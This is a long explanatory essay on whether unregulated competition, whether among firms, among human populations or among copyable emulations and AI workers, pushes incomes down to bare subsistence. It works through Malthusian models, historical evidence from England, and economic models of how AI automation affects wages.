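# Does unregulated competition between AI developers and between economies lead to bare subsistence?

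## What would it mean for competition to end at bare subsistence?

The claim that competition ends at bare subsistence means that when workers, firms, states or other agents compete without any outside limit, those that keep resources for other purposes lose ground to those that put everything into competing, until in the long run nobody has anything to spare. Bare subsistence is the state in which agents have no surplus, or almost none, beyond what they need to continue and to keep their place in the competition. An agent in that state may still own a lot of land or machinery, but it can't use any of that wealth for something else without falling behind.

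The idea comes from the study of human population, and its most famous version is in Thomas Robert Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). A history blog post, ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), summarizes the argument in simplified form as the claim that resources grow linearly while population grows exponentially, so population must outrun them. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied the argument to copies of minds instead of births. He asked what would happen to wages if computers could run duplicates of particular human minds, now usually called emulations, and expected a steep fall. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) raised the broader worry that competition might remove play, art and perhaps consciousness itself, since none of these need be useful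 to a competitor. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership in *Meditations on Moloch*, which names it after a god of child sacrifice. He called the general pattern a multipolar trap, in which competitors can do better on the one measure that decides who wins by giving up something else they value, but none is ahead once all of them have given it up.

### Three different claims

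The claim that competition leaves nothing over can apply to firms, to workers or to everyone. For firms, it means that competition drives economic profit to zero. Economic profit is revenue minus all costs, including the normal return that the capital could have earned elsewhere, so a firm with zero economic profit still pays its staff and its investors. For workers, it means that wages fall to the cost of keeping them alive or, if they are digital, running. In the strongest version, which covers owners as well as workers, agents eventually spend nothing on anything except competing, so leisure, art and generosity survive only where they earn back what they cost.

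One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Firms may earn no economic profit in an economy with high wages. Workers may earn only subsistence while the owners of capital live very well. According to a post on Econlib, an economics site, Hanson forecasts this second case, with intelligent machines that vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence while humans continue to consume far more than that. Hanson's 1994 essay also distinguishes poverty from the loss of other ends. He did not expect selection to make emulations as poor as possible, because poverty can be bad for long-run growth, but he did expect it to remove "frills" that contribute nothing to productivity.

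Zvi Mowshowitz's *Perfect Competition*, a widely discussed online post, starts from the textbook result that perfect competition eliminates economic profit, adds that wages fall to bare subsistence, and concludes that a world given over wholly to such competition loses all value to those within it. The step from profits to wages needs a further premise, which Mowshowitz supplies, that everything in this imagined world can expand without limit, so labour never runs short. But competition between firms gives no reason to believe that premise, and where labour is scarce, firms that compete harder bid wages up. Mowshowitz treats this as a toy model and argues that real competition must be imperfect, since plenty of value remains in the world. That may well be so, though value could also remain under very fierce competition if workers are not that abundant.

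### Free entry and zero profit

Economists study these questions using competitive equilibrium, a set of prices together with a plan for every firm and household. The university lecture *First Welfare Theorem* (2018) defines it by three conditions. Each firm's plan maximizes its profit at those prices. Each household chooses the best bundle it can afford, given what it owns and its share of the firms' profits. The plans together use no more of any good than is available, and any good left over has a price of zero. Free entry is the further assumption that new competitors can join at the same cost as existing ones. If the firms in a trade earn an economic profit, others have a reason to enter, and the extra output pushes the price down until the profit is gone.

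Suppose that demand for a good follows P = 20 − Q/10, where P is the price and Q is the number of units bought, and that each unit costs 8 to make, including the normal return on capital. A monopolist's profit is (P − 8) × Q, or 12Q − Q²/10, which is largest at Q = 60. The price is then 14 and the profit is 6 × 60 = 360. Buyers gain too, because nearly all of them would have paid more than 14. Their gain is the area between the demand curve and the price, which is ½ × 60 × (20 − 14) = 180.

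If anyone can now enter the market and produce at a cost of 8 per unit, any price above 8 attracts more sellers. The price therefore settles at 8, buyers take 120 units, and economic profit is zero. The buyers' gain is ½ × 120 × (20 − 8) = 720. They already had 180 of this under the monopoly, and another 360 used to be the monopolist's profit. The remaining 180 is new value from the 60 extra units that the monopolist held back to keep the price up, though buyers valued them at more than they cost to make.

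The total gain has risen from 540 to 720, and no other level of output would give more. (Economists also call this total "surplus", but it measures the gains from trade in one market, not what an agent has left after its necessary expenses.) So profit can be zero even when the total gain is as large as possible, with buyers receiving all of it. Wages are part of the cost of 8, but the example doesn't specify them, and the totals would be the same whether the workers were comfortable or hungry.

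Firms can also lose money for a time. Mowshowitz cites ride-hailing companies and, in some periods, airlines, which paid to enter a market in the hope of later profits. When too many firms do this and leaving is costly, they can keep selling below cost.

### What the first welfare theorem leaves open

The general result behind the example is the first welfare theorem. If a complete set of markets exists and everyone takes prices as given, any competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, which means that no feasible change could make one person better off without making another worse off. A change that helped somebody and harmed nobody would have to give those who gained bundles of goods they could not have afforded at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as the old one, provided that people always want a little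 more of something. Together, the new bundles would cost more than the economy's whole income. But firms were already maximizing profit at those prices, so no feasible production plan could yield goods worth that much, and the change is impossible.

The lecture notes *GE Analysis* (2025) describe the result as a minimal requirement of "no waste of resources". It is minimal in that an economy where one person owns nearly everything can meet it, since any gift to the others would leave the owner worse off.

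*Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) is the clearest illustration of how little the theorem protects anyone ("Walrasian" means competitive). Standard theory assumes that every person could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond dropped that assumption and showed that an equilibrium in which some people starve can still be Pareto efficient. Their example is an economy of small farmers who grow the same crop by the same method and differ only in how much land they own.

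Suppose that growing one unit of a crop takes one unit of land and one of labour, and that each farmer can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of the crop to live. If there are more than two units of land per head, labour is scarce, so land earns no rent and even a landless farmer earns two units of the crop, twice what they need to survive. Now suppose that there are only 1.5 units of land per head and that 40% of the farmers own none of it. The land can still grow 50% more than everybody needs. But the farmers offer more labour than the land can use, and competition for work pushes the wage down until a farmer's full labour buys exactly one unit of the crop. At that wage, there is work for three quarters of the population. The other quarter, all of them landless, starve, while the landowners consume an average of 2.25 units each.

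Both cases have perfect competition and zero economic profit, but they differ in how much land there is per worker and who owns it. Coles and Hammond found that redistributing land, or paying everyone a flat sum funded by an income tax, could keep everybody alive whenever that is physically possible. Food subsidies would not raise the share of people who survive.

A market may also fail to provide some things people want, even by the theorem's modest standard. Bostrom's example is the survival of agents who live for more than output. A million people might each want such agents to exist in the far future, but each knows their own contribution would make a negligible difference, so each spends the money on something else. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and the theorem does not cover it because nobody can sell the good only to those who pay.

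### Selection

Ownership and tastes stay fixed in a competitive equilibrium. For agents to end up with no purpose except competing, something has to change which agents exist or how much each kind controls. That process is selection, in which a population changes because some heritable types grow or survive more than others. Inheritance need not be genetic, since a firm can pass its habits to its successors and a program can pass its code to its copies.

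If one type of investor reinvests everything, its wealth might grow by 5% a year, while the wealth of another type that spends part of its income on things it enjoys grows by 3%. If the first type starts with 1% of all wealth, it holds half after about 240 years and more than 99% after 500. The spenders' share is then tiny, but their wealth has grown every year and they have enjoyed themselves throughout. Bostrom distinguishes between a type that loses its resources to rivals and dies out, and one that carries on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the whole. He thinks even the milder outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have served some better purpose. Even if he is right, a shrinking share of wealth does not put the spenders anywhere near subsistence.

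Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that his pessimism depends on assuming people are completely selfish, and that assuming they are 95% selfish instead removes most of it. This may be right for a fixed group of people responding to incentives, but it is a weaker answer to selection. If the unselfish 5% slows the growth of those who have it, that trait becomes rarer.

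History may offer a case in which selection favoured a worse life. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this reading of the evidence plausible and uses it to introduce the term "evolutionary future", meaning a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad or reduce anyone to subsistence.

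### The conditions for the strong claim

Competition can drive profits to zero with little more than free entry, but it drives wages to subsistence only if labour becomes abundant relative to whatever it works with. Several conditions must hold at once for all agents to stop spending on anything beyond subsistence and never resume. Bostrom did not argue that these conditions will hold, and wrote that we have no strong reason to assume either that they will or that they won't.

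- Competitors multiply faster than resources. Otherwise each has more to live on as time passes, as most people have had over the past two centuries. Bostrom points out that even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, at a rate of roughly t², whereas unchecked copying is exponential.
- Success is heritable. If the children of the frugal often turn out to be spendthrifts, or a successful firm's successors drop the habits that made it grow, the advantage leaks away.
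- Types vary. Somebody has to be willing to give up everything else in order to grow. Bostrom takes it for granted that a few people alive today would do so, and doubts that any society could keep such types from arising without banning most experiment and change.
- Others can take an agent's resources, or the resources that matter have no owner yet. Where property is secure, slow growers keep what they have, even if faster rivals claim everything new. Assadi's version of this protection is a strong defensive advantage, in which holding territory or resources costs much less than seizing them.
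- Nobody limits entry or copying. A world government could do so, Assadi argues, and so could a group of states that coordinated closely enough. A narrower rule might also go some way. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, population tends to rise to the limit of resources when newcomers receive a share from a common pool, and making parents pay for their own offspring or copies would avoid this.

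## When does population growth use up the gains from higher productivity?

A rise in productivity makes people richer at first. If they then raise more children, a larger population shares the same land, and income per head falls back. How much of the gain is left depends on how quickly population responds and whether productivity keeps rising.

### A Malthusian economy in numbers

In an economy that lives off its land, income per head is y = A(X/L)^½, where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and L is the number of people, all of whom work. The square root reflects diminishing returns. Twice as many people on the same land produce only 41% more, so each of them has 29% less. Population grows each year at the rate b·ln(y/y*), where y* is subsistence income, at which births and deaths balance, and b measures how strongly population growth responds to income. Population therefore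 grows when income is above y* and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose that X = 100, y* = 1 and A = 1. Population then holds steady at 100, because 1 × (100/100)^½ = 1. If an invention doubles A to 2, income also doubles and, with b = 0.02, population starts to grow by about 1.4% a year. This growth slows as more people share the land and stops when 2 × (100/L)^½ = 1, which means L = 400.

| Years after the invention | Income per head | Population |
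|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 69 | 1.41 | 200 |
| 139 | 1.19 | 283 |
| 208 | 1.09 | 336 |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 400 |

In the end the invention feeds 300 more people and leaves nobody richer, though several generations live better along the way.

Calling y* "subsistence" is slightly misleading, because the model doesn't require it to be near the edge of hunger. *The Malthusian Trap*, an introductory essay on LessWrong, similarly notes that "Malthusian" describes a relationship between population and income, not a particular standard of living. Where people marry late, or where many die of disease, births and deaths balance at a higher income. The economic historian Gregory Clark concluded that war, disorder and bad sanitation were "friends of mankind" before 1800, because they left more land for the survivors.

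### How growth can sustain a surplus

The invention in the example happened once. If technology instead grows every year at rate g, and land at rate x, income per head grows at g + x/2 minus half the rate of population growth. Income stops rising when population grows at 2g + x. Since population growth is also b·ln(y/y*), income settles where

ln(y/y*) = (2g + x)/b.

With g = 1%, x = 0 and b = 0.02, the right-hand side is 1, so income stays at about 2.7 times subsistence for as long as technological progress continues, even though population grows by 2% a year. If b were 0.1, the same progress would keep income only 22% above subsistence. If workers could multiply almost instantly, as copied minds might, income would be barely above subsistence.

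But growth of 1% a year would have been very fast for most of history. Over a thousand years, it would have multiplied the population almost 500 million times. Lemin Wu's *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) puts world population growth between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions at about 0.1% a year. If 2g + x was only 0.1% and b was 0.02, income would have settled about 5% above subsistence. On these numbers, people before 1800 would have been poor mainly because progress was slow.

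### What the records before 1800 show

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries to test Malthusian theory's central prediction that better technology should have led to larger populations but not higher incomes. To get a measure of technology that population had not itself caused, they used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming. Societies that farmed early had a long head start in writing, metalwork and transport.

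Among 147 countries in the year 1500, population density was about 1.1% higher for each 1% more time since the start of farming, after allowing for soil, latitude, access to water and continent. Some hidden advantage could have produced both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor also made an estimate using only the differences in timing that the number of local wild plants and animals suitable for domestication could predict. In the 96 countries with the necessary data, they estimated that 1% more time since the start of farming raised density by about 2.1%.

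The income data covered only 31 countries. In those countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per head, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better land also had a clear effect on density and hardly any on income.

This is what Malthus would have expected, but the test is weaker than it looks. With so few countries, the margin of error on the income effect runs from slightly below zero to above 0.4, so a modest gain in living standards could have gone unnoticed. The data are a bigger problem. The population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, and most of its numbers for years before 1500 are "little more than guesses", according to Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from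 their view of its economy, which could have built the link that Ashraf and Galor were looking for into the data. Wu similarly doubts the income figures, which the economist Angus Maddison may have estimated with a Malthusian past in mind. Ashraf and Galor still found no significant income effect in 1500 when they gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, but reweighting can't remove a bias that affects the whole series.

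England has much better records, and they also show how fast population responded. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to work out how much employers would pay for each quantity of labour. Wages can rise without any change in productivity if there are fewer workers, but when wages and population rise together, productivity has probably risen too.

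Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and real wages rose a great deal. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, and by 5% a decade in the early industrial period.

So more people did mean lower wages, as in the model. The response in the other direction, from wages to population, was very weak. Real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, and by the main estimate this added only about 3 percentage points per decade to population growth. In the terms used here, b was about 0.003 a year, and the margin of error includes zero. When Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for changes in how many days people worked, b came out at about 0.009, this time clearly above zero. After a plague, wages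 and population would have taken 356 years to get halfway back to normal on the lower estimate and 115 years on the higher one. (Two earlier studies of England put the figure at 107 and 431 years.)

If population growth responds only weakly to income, people can keep a larger surplus. With b between 0.003 and 0.009, world population growth of only 0.1% a year would go with incomes 12% to 40% above the level at which population stays constant. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate, using their higher estimate of b, that productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double the pre-industrial wage, and that 6% would quadruple it. The Malthusian model might therefore still account for the prosperity of ancient Rome, Song China or the Dutch golden age.

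Even a weak downward pull on wages from population growth can matter over a long period. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to nearly 20 million in 1860. The model predicts most of that growth from incomes, which rose as people worked more days. The additional workers held wages down. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages fell slightly although productivity was rising. Friedrich Engels blamed this stagnation on capitalists keeping the gains.

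The slowness also makes the theory hard to refute. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) simulated a Malthusian economy with random shocks, such as plagues and good harvests. In one run, living standards rose for 500 years and then crashed suddenly, and little happened for the next 400 years. A historian who saw only the first 500 years might well conclude that the model was wrong. Because the theory allows for such long periods of progress, it is also of little use for predicting what will happen in any given century.

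### Bread and flowers

Wu rejects the assumption behind all of this, that whatever makes people better off also makes them more numerous. He divides goods into "bread", meaning everything that helps a population grow, and "flowers", meaning things people enjoy but that do little to keep more of them alive. When bread production improves, the population grows until each person has as much bread as before, whereas better flower production gives each person more flowers. Living standards in the long run therefore depend on the ratio of flowers to bread, and they rise whenever the technology for flowers improves faster than the technology for bread.

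The division shows up in English data from the three centuries before 1800. Population growth responded when barley and oats, the staples of the poor, became cheaper relative to wages, even though they were only about a tenth of the economy. Cheaper wheat, beef or cloth made almost no difference. New crops and drinks fit the same pattern. Wu cites estimates that potatoes account for about a quarter of population growth in the Old World between 1700 and 1900, and that by the end of the eighteenth century tea, coffee and sugar had made English people as much better off as a 16% rise in income would have.

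Population can grow until it is limited by the food supply, as Malthus thought, and still leave people with a surplus, provided that some of the goods they enjoy do not increase the population. This is a serious objection to the claim that population growth leads to bare subsistence. In *Entertaining Malthus*, Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018) built a related model with a second good of this kind, and argue that the model, with technological change, fits much of the history of consumption and population.

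Wu accepts that living standards showed no lasting upward trend before the modern era, but finds this puzzling. World population grew about a thousandfold between the beginning of farming and 1800. For average living standards to stay flat, the output of luxuries and the output of food would have had to grow at the same rate for ten thousand years, and Wu sees no reason why they would. If anything, he would expect crafts to improve faster than farming, because craftsmen can divide their work more finely and keep their methods secret.

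His explanation is selection through migration. People tend to leave places rich in bread for places rich in flowers, and they take their skills and habits with them. Methods of feeding people therefore spread, while the arts of living well stay local or get diluted by newcomers. Pre-modern cities are an example of this migration. In northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, deaths in towns exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year, yet the towns grew by 0.32% a year because migrants from the countryside more than made up the loss.

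Wu tested the idea in a simulated world of 100 regions where luxury technology improved by 1% a decade and subsistence technology by 0.5%. Without migration, average living standards rose about tenfold in 10,000 years. When migrants carried their technology with them, the upward trend disappeared, even when only one person in a thousand moved each year to a neighbouring region twice as rich.

The simulation shows only that selection could have kept people poor. In the main version, newcomers' methods replace the locals' methods even when the locals' are better, which might happen in a conquest but is unlikely when a family moves to town. When Wu let people keep whichever method was better, living standards still eventually stopped rising, but at a higher level and only after about 20,000 years, longer than farming has existed. Living standards may also have stagnated less than he assumes.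 He cites newer estimates in which income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500.

### Why incomes escaped after 1800

Average income per head has risen about tenfold worldwide in the past two centuries, according to Ashraf and Galor, while population also grew greatly. Faster technological progress is part of the reason incomes rose, because a larger g in the formula means a larger surplus.

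Land also came to matter less. Before steam power, energy came mostly from people, animals and firewood, all of which need land for food or trees. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and more than nine tenths in 1850, when total energy use was about 28 times higher. As production came to depend less on land, an extra worker lowered wages less. The general version of the formula 2g/b is g/(αb), where α is the percentage by which wages fall when population rises by 1%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.49 before industrialization to 0.22 in 1860. With α at 0.22, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages 18-fold, even if people had kept responding to higher incomes as they did in 1860.

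In the demographic transition, countries moved from high birth and death rates to low ones. *Endogenous Fertility, Mortality and Economic Growth*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, notes that developing economies since the Industrial Revolution, and more recently those in Asia in particular, combined steady income growth with sharp falls in both rates. By the late nineteenth century, higher incomes had become associated with fewer births in England too. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that education had become more valuable, so parents invested more in each child and had fewer children, and that women had gained more say within marriage.

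Once higher income reduces population growth, b is negative and income in the model no longer returns to a fixed level. Slower population growth leaves more land and resources per person, which raises income further. Even then, escape from subsistence is not quite guaranteed, because a smaller population may also produce fewer inventions, which could lower g.

### Will high fertility come back?

People from large families tend to have large families themselves, so selection may eventually raise low birth rates. In most modern populations, though, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is weak.

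Suppose couples have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. Because more children grow up in large families than in small ones, the average child comes from a family with 2.6 children, one more than the average couple has. If 15% of that difference carries over to the children's own family size, the next generation will average 1.75 children per couple.

What happens next depends on why children resemble their parents in family size. If the cause is genetic, each generation can build on the gains of the last, and fertility would reach the replacement level of about 2.1 in roughly a century, other things being equal. If children only partly copy their parents and otherwise follow the norms of their society, most of the gain fades each generation and has to be made again, so average fertility would stall at just under 1.8. But other things have not been equal. Women worldwide now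 have fewer than half as many children as in the 1960s, a fall far larger than selection of this strength could undo in the same time.

Communities with very high birth rates could raise overall population growth sooner, because they pass on a whole way of life. The Old Order Amish of North America are the usual example. They have large families, most of their children join the church as adults, and their population doubles about every 20 years. The effect depends on retention, the share of children who stay in the community.

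If a group starts at 0.1% of a population and has six surviving children per couple, while everyone else just replaces themselves, its growth depends on how many of its children stay. If 85% stay, the group multiplies by 2.55 each generation and outnumbers the rest after eight generations, or a little over two centuries. If only half stay, it still multiplies by 1.5, but the children who leave add to the rest of the population, so the group makes up about 2% of the total after eight generations and never more than a quarter. Wu's towns similarly lasted for centuries with too few births of their own because people kept moving in from outside.

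Even if some children leave, the group keeps growing as long as more than a third stay, and eventually the whole population grows at the group's pace. Retention may also rise over time, if those who stay are the most attached to the community and pass that attachment on. But a community of a few hundred thousand can find cheap farmland and keep its distance from everyone else much more easily than one of a hundred million, so it would be rash to project its present growth over eight generations.

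A return to rapid population growth would not by itself bring back subsistence wages. If the population grew by 3.5% a year, about the rate of the Amish, technology would have to improve by 1.75% a year to keep income per head level in the model, or by less than 0.8% if land mattered only as much as it did in England in 1860. Faster progress would make people richer. But a population growing at 3.5% a year multiplies more than a thousand trillion times in a thousand years, and no plausible supply of resources could match that. Long before then, births would have to fall or deaths would have to rise. The outcome would be the one Malthus described only if people kept having large families until poverty stopped them.

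## What would workers who can be copied earn, and how would they live?

Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, which is one reason population responds so slowly to wages. Copying a trained worker would take only as long as building another computer. In his 1994 essay, Hanson explained how such copying could affect wages, using the example of a contract lawyer whose mind runs on a computer.

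Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of a lawyer. The lawyer would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start with nothing. She doesn't particularly want more lawyers like herself in the world, but she would agree if the copy's life was worth living, and she thinks it would be as long as a lawyer's wage covered some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, she would even agree to a copy that had to borrow money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She would agree to more copies for the same reason. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and she stops agreeing only when it reaches her minimum.

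Most emulations might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. But if some agreed and were too numerous to collude, the wage for contract lawyers would still fall to about the lowest that any capable emulation would accept. Many existing lawyers would lose their work, although there would be more lawyers than ever, and a large share of them would be copies of one person.

Few productive people alive today would work for only their upkeep, so wages might stop falling well above the cost of running a copy. Hanson expected selection to remove this limit. As wages fell, only people who "value life even when life is hard" would go on copying themselves, and their copies would share that attitude. Lenders would speed this up by seeking people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. An emulation who simply liked having many copies would do well for a time,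 but in the long run its lineage would lose out to those that invested for the highest return.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided the resulting wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and any extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. The training share could become tiny. If training a surgeon costs $1 million, each copy's share is $10,000 when there are a hundred copies, but only $1 when there are a million. Rare skills earn a lot today partly because every person has to learn them separately.

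A family of copies might keep its wages up by deciding centrally how many copies to make, much as a software company charges more than it costs to supply one more customer. This works only until another family learns to do the same work. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) estimated that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people had been emulated and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. A worker who earned four times its running costs would have a considerable surplus, so Hanson's estimate allows wages well above bare subsistence in the strict sense.

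### How much copying would leave over

The Malthusian formula gives a rough estimate of how much surplus could remain. Income settles where ln(y/y*) = (2g + x)/b, and y* is now the cost of running one worker. For England before 1870, b was below 0.01. If copying raised b to 2, the population would quadruple in a year when income was twice the running cost. With technological progress of 1% a year and a fixed supply of whatever is scarce, such as land or energy, income would then settle 1% above the running cost. If the scarce resource doubled every year, income would settle about 43% above it.

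Even a b of 2 may be too low, since Bostrom thought a population of emulations could double in days. If the population doubled in a week whenever income was twice the running cost, b would be 52. If resources then doubled every year, income would be only 1.4% above the running cost.

Settling space could not keep up for long either. If expansion at the speed of light adds resources at Bostrom's rate of roughly t², the total supply grows as t³. Its annual growth rate after t years is then 3/t, or 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. With b at 2 and no further technological progress, income would be 16% above the running cost after ten years of expansion, 1.5% above after a hundred, and 0.15% above after a thousand. For the same reason, Bostrom argued that a government that promised every copy a minimum income without limiting copying would very quickly go bankrupt, however fast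 its economy grew.

These figures are only as accurate as the value used for b, and nobody can measure b for a population that doesn't exist. They also assume that all workers are interchangeable and that anyone may copy them. A law against copying would keep b lower if governments could enforce it.

Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive well before other kinds of AI could do most human work. In the io9 interview, he estimated that such AI was two to four centuries away at the then-current rate of progress. AI has since advanced much faster, and no one has yet emulated a human brain, so the copyable workers that people compete with will probably be AI systems. The economics of copying is much the same, except that an AI system may have no wage below which it would refuse to work.

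### Could human wages hold up?

Even if an AI system could do someone's job for a few cents of electricity, an employer might still pay a person more than that to do it. *We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Each job takes a certain amount of computing power to replicate, and the wage for that job converges to the value of the computing power that an employer saves by hiring a person.

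Suppose one unit of computing power adds $1 a year to output and replacing an accountant takes 60,000 units. Hiring an accountant frees those units for other work, so the accountant is worth $60,000 a year. If a country has a million such workers and 60 billion units of computing power, it produces $120 billion a year, and half of that goes to labour. If its computing power then grows a hundredfold, output rises above $6 trillion. The accountants still earn $60,000 each, but labour's share of output falls to about 1%, and it approaches zero as computing power keeps growing.

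More efficient AI doesn't necessarily reduce these wages. If every job needed half as many units, each unit would produce twice as much, and an accountant would still be worth $60,000. The electricity for each task would cost little, but electricity would be very valuable because it could do so much.

Some jobs might remain wholly human. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, which could stay at its present scale while the rest of the economy grew. In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people may still do some supplementary work without it. Employers leave that work to people only because they cost less than the computing power needed to replace them, so it isn't a source of rising wages.

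Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In competitive markets, workers would not remain in jobs where they added less than that.

Individuals could still do badly. If limited computing power is holding automation back, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, workers may suddenly lose the last task they can do better than a machine, along with the extra pay that scarcity brought. Workers in a zone without AI would also have to compete with the AI economy to buy land, energy and materials. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about total wages fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

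### How wages could fall below human subsistence

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* was published in January 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett treats a large number of AI workers as an enormous increase in the supply of labour. Scarce resources are central to his argument because, if the things that labour works with don't increase as much, each worker adds less to output and wages fall.

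In an economy with a standard production function, labour might receive 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI increases the workforce a thousandfold while capital and land stay the same, wages fall by 94%. Something like this could happen if companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories and railways. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling productivity makes up the loss.

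For this reason, Barnett thinks wages could plausibly hold up or even rise for many years after AI can do every job. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding workers and capital to the same land lowers wages. In the example, the decline is slow, because workers and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth. The decline would be faster if land were harder to replace than this production function assumes.

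Malthus's mechanism puts a floor under human wages, because a shrinking population makes labour scarce. With AI workers, a shrinking human population no longer makes labour scarce, and the floor becomes the cost of running an AI system. That might be much less than the cost of feeding a person, particularly if demand for data centres pushed up the price of farmland. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

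Two centuries of adding capital have raised wages, but earlier machines needed people to run them, and growing industries needed labour that only people could supply. AI is also capital, but if it can do the new jobs too, it may not raise wages as earlier machines did. A better argument against falling wages is that AI won't take over everything at once. Regulation, distrust of AI in management and a preference for human staff could all protect some jobs, and Barnett says that his odds reflect this.

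Another common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specializes in what it gives up least to produce. On this view, people would still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. Barnett accepts this but points out that the principle sets no minimum price, so a person may gain from a trade and still not earn enough to live on.

### When does full automation lower wages?

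In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell set out when each side would be right. He assumed that machines, including computers and robots, become very plentiful and can produce everything people consume. The effect on wages then depends on whether doubling all labour and machinery doubles output, and on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or people still add something a little different.

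| When labour and machinery double, output | Wages if people still add something different | Wages if machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Doubles | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Rise | Rise |

The top row describes an economy short of land or other natural resources, which is Barnett's long-run case. Trammell doubts we are close to that. Payments for natural resources are a small share of today's economy, so he considers the middle row a reasonable approximation for now. Barnett replied that he and Trammell had set out almost exactly the same conditions, and that he finds the conditions for very low wages fairly plausible. They therefore disagree mostly about how soon resources would run short, and neither has a precise forecast.

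Trammell also found that wages could fall without a shortage of land. Suppose goods can be produced either by machines alone or by people with equipment. If the machine-only method improves faster, investors move their capital into it, leaving people with less equipment to work with. When equipment accounts for a third of output in the human sector, a hundredfold improvement in the machine-only method makes investors withdraw 99.9% of that equipment, and wages fall by 90%. To prevent the fall, the technology that helps human workers would have to improve tenfold in the same period. This seems a more immediate danger than a shortage of land, since companies may well put more effort into replacing workers than into equipping them.

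People and AI systems might also stop trading with each other. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, studied agents who pass a fixed stock of money around. Each agent always spends the same share of its money on its own products and the rest on other agents' products. Agents keep the money they spend on their own products and can spend it again. If your only trading partner spends everything on you, you end up with all the money if you also spend everything on yourself, but only half if you spend everything on your partner. Buying from your partner is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar spent there brings you at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on your own products. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents never trade in equilibrium unless both can get at least twice the benefit per dollar from each other's products.

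They then consider two very capable AI agents and two humans, where either AI offers every buyer better value than either human does, so the AIs buy nothing from the humans. Any money the humans spent on buying from the AIs would never return to them, so the humans buy only from each other or themselves and gain nothing from the AIs' abilities.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit of each dollar is fixed. In a real market, people could cut their prices until an AI system found something worth buying, which is how comparative advantage normally works. Without trade, people would also be no worse off than before, as long as they kept enough land and energy to run their own economy, like Restrepo's workers in a zone without AI.

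### Low wages with high incomes

Low wages make people poor only if they have no other income. In the accountant example, computing power eventually earns $6 trillion a year. If the million workers owned it in equal shares, each would receive $6 million a year on top of a $60,000 wage. If one worker in a hundred owned all of it, the other 99 would have only their wages.

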